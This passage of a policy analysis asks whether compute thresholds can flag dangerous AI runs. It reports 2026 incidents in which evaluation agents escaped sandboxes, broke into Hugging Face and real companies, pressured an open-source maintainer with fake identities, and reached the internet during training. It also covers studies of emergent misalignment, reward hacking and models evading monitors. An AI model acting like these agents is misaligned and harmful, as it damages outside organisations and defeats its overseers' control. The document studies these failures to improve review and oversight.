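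The base model may also come from another company. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model that Alibaba released, and a laboratory that did the same might never have examined the base model.

A review of the base model can therefore cover later gains only if the reviewers try to bring out abilities it doesn't yet show, for example by fine-tuning it themselves. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means adding protections before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's original sixfold buffer worked similarly.

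### Distillation

To distill R1, DeepSeek used it to produce about 800,000 training examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each, and fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba and Meta on them. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model for two to three passes through the data takes about 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, and 1/60 to 1/40 of a 10^23 FLOP threshold.

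| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Same size, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model by a wide margin. The low-compute distillation run benefited from the compute used to train the teacher, which isn't counted in the run's own FLOP.

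Other developers took this further. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports a 72-billion-parameter model that, after supervised fine-tuning alone, almost matched R1 on AIME 2024 with 79.2% but scored about six points below it on GPQA Diamond. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, lists a model that reached 79.7% on AIME 2024 after its developers trained DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student further with reinforcement learning.

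These results may overstate the students' capability, because mathematics contests are close to what they trained on. The smallest student beats GPT-4o on AIME 2024 but is 16 points behind it in science. The teacher's lead also seems larger on newer problems. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested the 32-billion-parameter student repeatedly and found averages of 71.0% on AIME 2024 and 56.7% on AIME 2025. R1 scored 79.8% and 75% in DeepSeek's own tests, so the student was about 9 points behind on the older contest and 18 on the newer one. The set-ups may have differed, and single runs of the student on AIME 2024 ranged from 60% to 80%, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

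Some reported gains from low-compute training after distillation don't hold up when retested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student. Only one showed a robust improvement across the tests. Two others improved on AIME 2024, but little of that gain carried over to AIME 2025.

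The shortfall outside the training subjects is less reassuring for safety than it looks, because the person who distills a model chooses the training questions. Someone who wants help with hacking would choose questions about hacking, and the model's weakness in a subject like chemistry would matter little to them.

DeepSeek's students were already capable, pre-trained models before distillation. The small model in run D, the invented laboratory's distillation, starts from random weights, so it might learn less from its teacher, though the laboratory would have to test this.

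### Scaffolding

Scaffolding is the software around a model, such as tools, memory and control loops, that lets it do more without further training. The clearest recent measurement of its effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the programs that connect the model to the games), keeping the model's parameters the same.

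| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps as it plays | Notes it has chosen to keep | Its reasoning from earlier requests, with long conversations condensed |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the test | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapter lets the model reuse earlier work. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models like for like, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both harnesses so that readers can tell the scores apart. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model itself a step change in performance.

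Both the model and the harness mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Moving from Sol to Astra on that harness added about 55 points, and changing Astra's harness added another 37. Using the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7%, well above its best score on the Standard harness.

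The improvement didn't take more compute at inference either. ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses. A compute threshold would miss this change however it counted FLOP, because training compute stayed the same and each run used less compute.

It makes little practical difference to a reviewer whether the adapter added capability or the Standard harness was holding Astra back by discarding its reasoning. Either way, what a model can do in an experiment depends on the experiment's software.

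A fixed piece of scaffolding may become less useful as models improve. Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting helped more recent models less, perhaps because they already reason this way without being told to. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) may show the same pattern. Retained reasoning and condensed conversations, the same kind of features as in the adapter, tripled Sol's score but raised Astra's only 1.6-fold. However, Astra started at 62.7%, so it couldn't have gained much more before reaching the maximum of 100%.

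However, Davidson and colleagues note that some methods work only on sufficiently large models, and that step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more. A fair test would apply the same scaffold to several generations of models, on tasks hard enough that none comes close to a perfect score. Until someone does that, a laboratory shouldn't assume that scaffolding gains will fade, especially since developers keep writing new scaffolding for new models.

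### More computation at the time of use

A model can also spend more compute on each question by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues forced their model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. This raised its AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains flattened at six additions per question, and forcing the model to continue too often could lead to repetitive loops. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), later versions of the model combined longer reasoning with several independent attempts.

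The benefit of voting over repeated answers depends on the model. DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME 2024 problem 64 times and submit its most common answer, which raised its score from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%. Training a model to reason increased the benefit of extra computation at the time of use, so the two gains can build on each other.

Reasoning through a single problem takes very little compute. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on contest problems. At two operations per active parameter for each token, 64 such attempts take about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly one part in 80 million of the base model's pre-training. Davidson and colleagues point out that this compute matters when millions of people use a model, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to show that it can do something once. Many dangerous tasks, such as finding one serious software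 flaw, also need to be done only once.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that extra computation at the time of use may let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do something that would otherwise require 10^26. These figures are illustrative, and the flattening that Muennighoff and colleagues saw suggests that such a large substitution won't be possible for every task. ARC Prize also notes that scores typically level off as models spend more time reasoning. Ansari also observes, with better support, that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked US order counts any of this computation.

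### What cumulative compute would catch

If a laboratory sorted its work by cumulative compute instead of each run's own FLOP, the examples above would look like this:

| Change | Training compute of the change | Effect on cumulative compute |
|---|---|---|
| s1 fine-tuning | About 10^19 FLOP | Base model's total, plus about 0.01% |
| R1-Zero reinforcement learning | About 10^22 FLOP | Base model's total, plus 0.1% to 0.5% |
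| R1's 32-billion-parameter student | About 2 × 10^21 FLOP | Student's base model; the teacher's training may not count |
| Astra's second harness | None | None |
| 64 attempts at a problem | None | None |

With a cumulative threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a reviewer would see R1-Zero and, in the invented laboratory, run B. Distillation is harder to catch. The totals for R1's student models at least include the compute used to train their base models, but run D would stay well below the threshold unless the laboratory also counted the compute used to train the teacher.

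Counting cumulative compute would also flag far too many runs. Suppose half of the invented laboratory's 22,000 quarterly runs start from a model above the threshold. All 11,000 would need review, but the laboratory's reviewers can finish only 300. They couldn't use cumulative compute to choose which ones, because it is nearly identical for every run on the same base model. A fine-tune that changes the model's tone and one with a gain of 5 might each add 0.1% to the total.

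Changes to scaffolding and to computation at the time of use would still go uncounted, since they don't affect the total. Training is also hard for regulators to check. Ansari notes in an earlier paper that companies report their own compute figures, and that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking whether distillation or fine-tuning has been used to get around a threshold.

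A laboratory could handle some of this with a safety buffer, but the buffer's size would depend heavily on the expected gain. Suppose a dangerous ability normally appears in models trained with 10^26 FLOP. If methods that use little compute can bring a gain of 5, the laboratory should have protections ready for any base model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP or more. If the gain can reach 20, as Davidson and colleagues found for several methods, that level falls to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the invented laboratory's strongest model would already need protections.

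## Which dangers do not depend on the size of the run?

A small job can do harm without making any model more capable. It may give a strong model tools and a task the model can't complete honestly, or train a model on a few thousand bad examples. Some experiments produce a dangerous model on purpose. The clearest cases are from the summer of 2026, when evaluations that involved no training went wrong and models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real organizations.

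### Tests that trained nothing

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the main model was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it ran with fewer safeguards than customers' models have. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access. Instead they exploited flaws in a shared internal service, used it to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

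The tasks themselves encouraged cheating. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI also had warnings it didn't act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet. When the shared service broke down in early July, the people leading the response didn't understand why those sightings mattered, so they rebuilt the service and the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitors weren't running on these evaluations, and it later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

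Anthropic found its own incidents by looking for them after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, affecting three organizations in total. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

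The three models involved behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data. In all four of its runs it recognized that the system was real, but it didn't stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
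- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents took place in April, and Anthropic found all three in late July. It had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after each evaluation. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare, because a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six runs involved. Checking the network before the tests began would have been much more effective, since all six runs depended on the same mistake.

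The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of cybersecurity exercises with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so no model had to escape its test environment. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

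Some task prompts contained errors that led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. AISI also had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and acknowledges that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

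AISI's figures give a rare comparison between models under similar conditions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. This may exaggerate the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models, but the choice of model clearly mattered.

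A threshold on training compute would have missed these tests, because they used no training compute. Counting the compute used to run the models wouldn't have helped much. If the invented laboratory's strongest model, with 200 billion active parameters, processed ten million tokens in one test, it would use about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. Reaching 10^23 FLOP would take 25,000 such tests.

Sorting tests by their base model would have selected the dangerous ones, along with nearly all the harmless ones. Thousands of tests can share one environment, which a reviewer only has to examine once, so this is less work than it sounds. The environment also affects the risk by more than any FLOP count could show. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

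### A training run with a safety case

A similar failure happened during training in September. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train a research model to find information. The model had to identify a person from a blog post and some biographical clues, and was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the model found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 20 queries to a public chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. Kahn points out that this was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had reported since it announced tighter security in August.

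A compute threshold might have selected this run for review, but the run already had a safety case. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the safety case's two assumptions from OpenAI's incident report. OpenAI wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. It also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, which was right in this case. The highest-level alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful contact, and a person was investigating three minutes later, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), a Chinese news article.

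But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Monitors had also graded some earlier attempts as less serious than they were, and one system for detecting this kind of network activity didn't cover this training environment. OpenAI's reward signal had correctly penalized the behavior, but that wasn't enough to prevent it.

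Reviewers therefore have to do more than choose the right runs. A reviewer who reads that a sandbox has no internet access learns only what its designers intended. Someone still has to try to get out of the sandbox, and to trigger a false alarm to see whether the run stops.

| Incident | Would the run's own training compute have triggered review? | Would its base model? | What a reviewer needed to check |
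|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | No | Yes | Whether monitoring covered the test, and earlier signs of trouble |
| Anthropic, April to July | No | Yes | Whether the network was really closed |
| AISI, July | No | Yes, if AISI knew the model's compute | Whether the test needed open internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Possibly | Yes | Whether the network limits and the automatic stop worked |

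### Small experiments run by strong agents

The agent that launches a run may also be more dangerous than the model the run trains. The Foretellix CTO Blog, written by a specialist in testing chips and self-driving cars, discusses an internal OpenAI model that misbehaved on long tasks for employees. In the case it describes, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

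A good attempt takes only a few minutes on one server with eight GPUs. Five minutes on eight H100s is at most 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, and the small language model it produces is harmless. A review form that covered only the training run would make this look like one of the safest experiments in the laboratory. The form would also need to cover what is operating the run, because a capable agent with access to a research cluster poses much the same risk whether it is training a tiny model or a large one.

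### A few thousand bad examples

Training can also change how a model behaves without making it much more capable. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The fine-tuned model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. On eight questions the researchers selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

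The controls are the most useful part of the experiment for a reviewer. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, and so did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user's request gave a legitimate reason for it, such as a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore mattered, and a reviewer who checked only for insecure code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

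This takes very little compute. If each example has 500 tokens, one pass through the data with a 32-billion-parameter model uses about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 1/170,000 of a 10^23 FLOP threshold. One H100 can do this in half an hour.

Other researchers soon reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used narrow datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and almost always stayed coherent, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million parameters. OpenAI's researchers found internal features linked to toxic outputs, and ways to detect and reverse the change, according to *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor. OpenAI's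 paper reports that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behavior.

These experiments mostly measure what models write in answer to questions. A model that praises tyranny in a chat won't necessarily sabotage anything when it has tools, and one with 500 million parameters couldn't do much harm anyway. The concern is greater when a laboratory fine-tunes its strongest model for a narrow purpose and gives the result to other researchers, who have no reason to test its general behavior.

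The effect may not need examples of bad conduct. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat on its rewards but didn't demonstrate it. Some documents made the models cheat more, and others made them cheat less. The researchers call the work preliminary.

### Eighty flawed environments

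Models can also pick up bad habits from reinforcement learning, even when nobody has written a harmful example. In an Anthropic experiment described by The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive and sabotage. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post that quotes the study, lists sabotage of safety research and cooperation with hackers among the results. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable limited the spread from cheating to other misbehavior, a result that resembles the insecure-code control.

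Anthropic's August 2026 experiment used a much stronger model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's researchers deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments with known flaws. Models had already cheated in some of these environments during real training runs, and quality reviews had found that models could cheat in the others.

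They then put the model into simulated scenarios, some based on the July incidents. Another language model invented the result of every action, so nothing reached a real computer. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems, including those of outside organizations. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, to give advice on biological weapons when a grader would reward it, and to get around safety monitoring to cheat.

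Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change. The evidence would be stronger with a third model trained for equally long on 80 sound environments, since long reinforcement learning on any difficult task might make a model more persistent. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating during training is the only cause of the summer's incidents, and its public models had trained on some flawed environments without becoming nearly as bad.

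The dose matters, and Anthropic's records suggest that flawed environments are common. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and, during the freeze, flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

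Compute tiers apply to whole runs, but a model can learn to cheat from a few environments within a run. A large run may draw on many environments, each using a small part of its FLOP, so a reviewer could approve the run without anyone having opened the ones that teach cheating. Reviewing each environment once, before any run can use it, is a better check. Anthropic discovered bad habits in its Mythos Preview model only during training, and had to discard three days of it. The model had started to address notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one, apparently because other tasks had.

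### Harm on purpose

The 80-environment experiment is a dangerous kind of research because it aimed to produce a misaligned version of a strong model. The researchers needed to be more careful the better it worked. The simulated tools kept the testing safe, but the model's parameters remained a hazard for as long as Anthropic kept them.

If the invented laboratory repeated the experiment with as many attempts as in run B, it would use 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of the review threshold. A few weeks later, a colleague might mistakenly use the resulting model as the base for another project. The laboratory's record of which model came from which would need to include a warning as well as a FLOP count. Preferably, software would also block the model from loading outside its own project.

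Some tests are dangerous in the same way even though they train nothing. Anthropic now asks the organizations that test its unreleased models to have each model try to break out of the sandbox before an evaluation begins. The model must stop and report if it succeeds, and the test is run under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This test needs more containment than the evaluation it protects, because a model that succeeds has done what a laboratory fears in other runs.

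Biological data raises a similar problem. As a safety measure, the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Virus genomes are short, so a later run to train the model on them would be small. That run might well fail to produce anything useful to an attacker, but a reviewer couldn't judge this from its FLOP count. The reviewer would have to know what was in the dataset and why the researcher wanted it there.

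### Training on reasoning by accident

Researchers cannot report a mistake they don't know they will make, so review before launch may miss it however the laboratory sorts its runs. One such mistake is rewarding or punishing the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitors read this reasoning to find out what the model is planning, and training on it in this way may teach the model to write reasoning that looks harmless while it behaves as before.

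Anthropic found in 2026 that several faulty settings had caused a fraction of its runs to train on reasoning. OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake on May 7, according to *AI News*, a post in an online community. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller ones, and OpenAI saw no clear signs that their reasoning had become harder to monitor.

That is somewhat reassuring, but a model that had learned to hide its reasoning well might also show no clear signs. OpenAI expects its reasoning monitors to give early warning of the next incident like the one at Hugging Face, so a fault in one small run could weaken that safeguard in every later run that starts from the same model. As a technical remedy, Anthropic now requires its environments and rewards to follow an agreed specification, with measures to keep rewards away from reasoning. This applies to ten-minute runs as well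 as long ones.

### Common conditions

All the incidents of 2026 involved a strong model with tools and some route to a network, intended or not. In most of them, the task was also flawed, or too hard for the model to finish in the intended way. ExploitGym contained problems no model had solved, some of Anthropic's fictional targets couldn't be reached, and the search tool in September returned irrelevant results. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so misbehavior doesn't require a flawed task.

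The models seem to have been trying to finish their tasks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing a goal of their own, and that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, described the agents' behavior as score-seeking. This makes some of the danger easier to predict, because a reviewer can ask what a model would do if it was trying only to maximize its score and had no honest way to do so.

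Size still matters in terms of how long an agent works. OpenAI found that the agents behind the July attack had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they worked for longer. Limiting how long an agent may spend on one attempt could therefore prevent some incidents, even though such a limit is unrelated to training compute.

The insecure-code experiments share few of these conditions. Small models with no tools also showed the effect, and there the problem came from the data. Asking about the base model would therefore identify the July tests but could miss a fine-tune that later became the base for a stronger model.

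### How little the cases reveal about frequency

This evidence is not enough to estimate how often small runs go wrong, because neither Anthropic nor AISI sampled ordinary research and they counted different things. Anthropic's figure of 6 in 141,006 is for break-ins across many kinds of test, while AISI's figure of 10 in 122 is for any unsanctioned action in a few exercises with open internet access.

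Companies also choose much of what the public learns. In a separate article, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*, OpenAI said afterwards that it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be reported in research publications. The company has since acknowledged dozens more incidents.

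Even a company that wants to disclose everything can report only what it has found. Of the three organizations that Claude broke into, the two that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. Working out whether a ten-minute test is less risky than a month of training would also require a list of small runs in which nothing happened, and nobody publishes one.

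## How do researchers split or relabel work to stay below a threshold?

When a laboratory lets small runs start at once but makes large ones wait for review, researchers have a reason to keep their runs small, at least on paper. They can split an experiment into several runs, relabel it as an exempt kind of work, or trim it to just under the threshold. Other runs fall just under the threshold for reasons unrelated to review.

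No published study or incident report documents researchers avoiding review in these ways inside an AI laboratory. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because no laboratory has published a compute rule for single runs or a list of its runs. Better evidence comes from mergers, public contracts and construction projects, where thresholds have existed for decades and outsiders can count the cases above and below them.

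### Four ways to end up below the line

Splitting divides one experiment into runs that each stay below the threshold. With the invented laboratory's threshold of 10^23 FLOP, run C, the familiar pre-training run of 3 × 10^23, could become four runs of 7.5 × 10^22, each continuing from the model the last one produced. The final model would be much the same as if the laboratory had trained it in one run. A team could also use 3 × 10^23 FLOP to test 60 settings in parallel, at 5 × 10^21 each. Because each model would get so little compute, this would mostly increase the chance of an accident rather than produce a stronger model.

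Researchers can relabel work by changing how they describe it without changing the work itself. They might call a short training run an evaluation, or describe a new project as the continuation of an approved one. Any exemption gives them a reason to do this. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that developers leave activities that only reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, out of their compute totals, so that counting compute doesn't discourage safety work. They recognize that some developers would present ordinary work as safety work, and want a written justification that an auditor can check.

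A researcher who planned a run of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP might trim it to 9.9 × 10^22. This obeys the rule, but by Ho and colleagues' average slope, the model's score would fall by only about 3% of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The researcher could also leave the run unchanged and lower the compute estimate instead. If the chips reach 35% of their peak speed, assuming 15% lowers the estimate from 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to 5.1 × 10^22.

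Runs can cluster just below a threshold innocently when budgets or default settings make many of them the same size. Suppose the invented laboratory's scheduler stops jobs after three days and its standard large allocation is 1,024 H100 chips. At 35% utilization, a run that uses the full three days takes 9.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Many runs would then fall just below 10^23, even if none of the researchers had heard of the threshold.

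### Mergers

US law requires companies to notify the government of large mergers and then wait 10 to 30 days before closing. In 2001 the reporting threshold rose from $10–15 million to $50 million. The change affected only which mergers companies had to report, not which were legal.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used the change to find out what notification had been preventing. It compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies had to report before and after the change, and within each group it compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm customers, with other mergers. Notifications fell by 70% and investigations of the newly exempt mergers by about 90%, according to Wollmann's later summary in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. The *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) estimates that the change led to about 324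 additional mergers between competitors a year.

These companies didn't need to split or trim anything, because the new threshold already exempted their deals. They started making deals they probably would not have attempted under the old rule. The same could happen in a laboratory. If it measures the risk of its small runs before introducing a threshold, it may underestimate their risk afterward, because the threshold can change which small runs people choose to do.

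Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objected that the word "stealth" implies bad intentions and harm to competition, and that Wollmann's data could not show that the extra mergers were harmful. Wollmann's study of US dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this objection. It covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of which companies had to report. When a reported acquisition would have created a highly concentrated local market, the government forced the sale of the clinic in nearly 90% of cases. It almost never did so for exempt acquisitions, even when the result was a local monopoly. After exempt acquisitions that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%.

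A merger's size can be a poor guide to its harm. A local market may have only two dialysis clinics, each worth $3 million to $5 million, so one small acquisition can remove all competition. But dialysis is one industry, and Wollmann chose it partly because its patients' health is easy to measure, so this evidence doesn't show that the typical exempt merger does harm.

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, looked for trimming in company acquisitions and found about 40% more deals than expected just below the values that trigger review. Contracts for these deals tended to leave more room to negotiate and assign a lower value. According to a 2021 summary of the same research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, buyers also paid lower premiums. The share prices and profit margins of the buyers and their competitors rose afterwards, as did product prices,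 which suggests that some of the deals weakened competition.

In 2020 the agencies investigated only about 8.4% of reported mergers worth up to $50 million more than the threshold, according to *Stealth Mergers* (2024). Companies that stay below it also avoid a fee and a wait. Researchers in a laboratory that reviews every run above its threshold would have a stronger reason to stay below it, although they have much less money at stake.

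Exemption seems to affect what people write down too. In his later study, Wollmann examined over 123,000 mergers and found that almost 60% had no published value. After 2001, the number of mergers without published values grew by nearly 50% relative to those with them. He worked out some of the missing values from company accounts, and most fell between about $10 million and $100 million, so the original rule would have required notification for most of those mergers. He concludes that many companies left the value unpublished to avoid attention. Researchers might likewise write vaguer descriptions of runs that nobody will review, so it would help to have software fill in the base model and the compute.

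### Public contracts and divided projects

Governments usually require open competition for large contracts and let officials choose among a few firms for small ones. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studied a Czech reform that gave officials this freedom below certain contract values. Contracts then clustered just below those values, and these contracts were more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners, which makes corruption a plausible motive in some cases.

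*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) found a less worrying result in Italy. It compared public works on either side of a threshold. Where officials had more freedom, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the works did no worse on the observed measures. Work below a threshold can therefore differ from work above it without being worse.

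European environmental law has had to deal with splitting. Developers must assess the effects of certain large projects before starting them, and member states may use size limits to decide which other projects need assessment. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for relying on size alone for projects such as peat extraction. Many small sites could each stay under the limit and together seriously damage a bog.

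In 2004 the court ruled against Spain over about 13 kilometers of railway, part of the much longer line between Valencia and Tarragona. Spain had not assessed the section as a long-distance railway, arguing that the work only improved an existing line. The court rejected this argument because an authority could otherwise avoid assessment by cutting any long line into short sections. The case involved both a short section and a milder label, and the court didn't need to decide whether anyone had meant to avoid the rule.

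These rulings show that splitting and relabelling occur often enough to reach the courts, but they don't show how common they are.

### The Chernobyl test

A well-known case of a misleading label is the test that preceded the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. According to INSAG-7, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1992 revision of its first report on the accident, the plant's staff wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply stopped could power the pumps until the emergency diesel generators took over. They treated this as an electrical test.

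INSAG-7 reprints the findings of a Soviet commission, which thought that such tests should have been classified as tests of the whole reactor unit. The plant would then have agreed the program with the reactor's designers and the regulator, which the rules of the time did not require. The test's label matched what the engineers wanted to learn, so nobody had to disguise the test.

The danger came from the reactor, which was unstable at low power, and not from the electrical equipment. INSAG-7 gives the reactor's design a larger share of the blame than the agency's first report did. An outside review might still have missed the problem, but the designers knew more about the reactor's behavior than the people who planned the electrical test.

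A similar mistake could happen in a laboratory. An engineer might test whether a new storage system can keep up with reinforcement learning by running the strongest model for an hour with permission to execute code. The engineer would honestly call this a storage test. The run would go in the lowest tier if the engineer had to report its purpose on the review form, but not if the engineer had to report which model it uses and what the model can do.

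### How to measure bunching

Bunching is an unusually large number of runs just below a threshold, with a gap just above it. To measure it, an analyst sorts runs into bins by size, estimates how many each bin would hold without a threshold, and compares that with the actual count. The estimate comes from bins far enough from the threshold that researchers had no reason to move runs into or out of them.

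Suppose a busy laboratory has a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and the neighboring bins hold about 100 runs each:

| Compute of the run | Expected runs | Actual runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 to 7.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 7.9 × 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| 10^23 to 1.26 × 10^23 FLOP | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| 1.26 to 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The surplus of runs below the threshold matches the gap above it, so about 60 runs have probably moved from above to below. A count of 100 would normally vary by about 10 by chance, so a difference of 60 is very unlikely to be an accident.

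Smaller laboratories have more trouble detecting runs that were moved below the threshold. If the number of runs falls smoothly with size, the invented laboratory makes about 30 runs a quarter in each bin near its threshold, and chance changes that count by five or six. It would notice if 18 runs moved but not if six did. With a year of records, each bin would hold about 120 runs, and a shift of 24 would be just large enough to notice.

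The four behaviors should leave different patterns:

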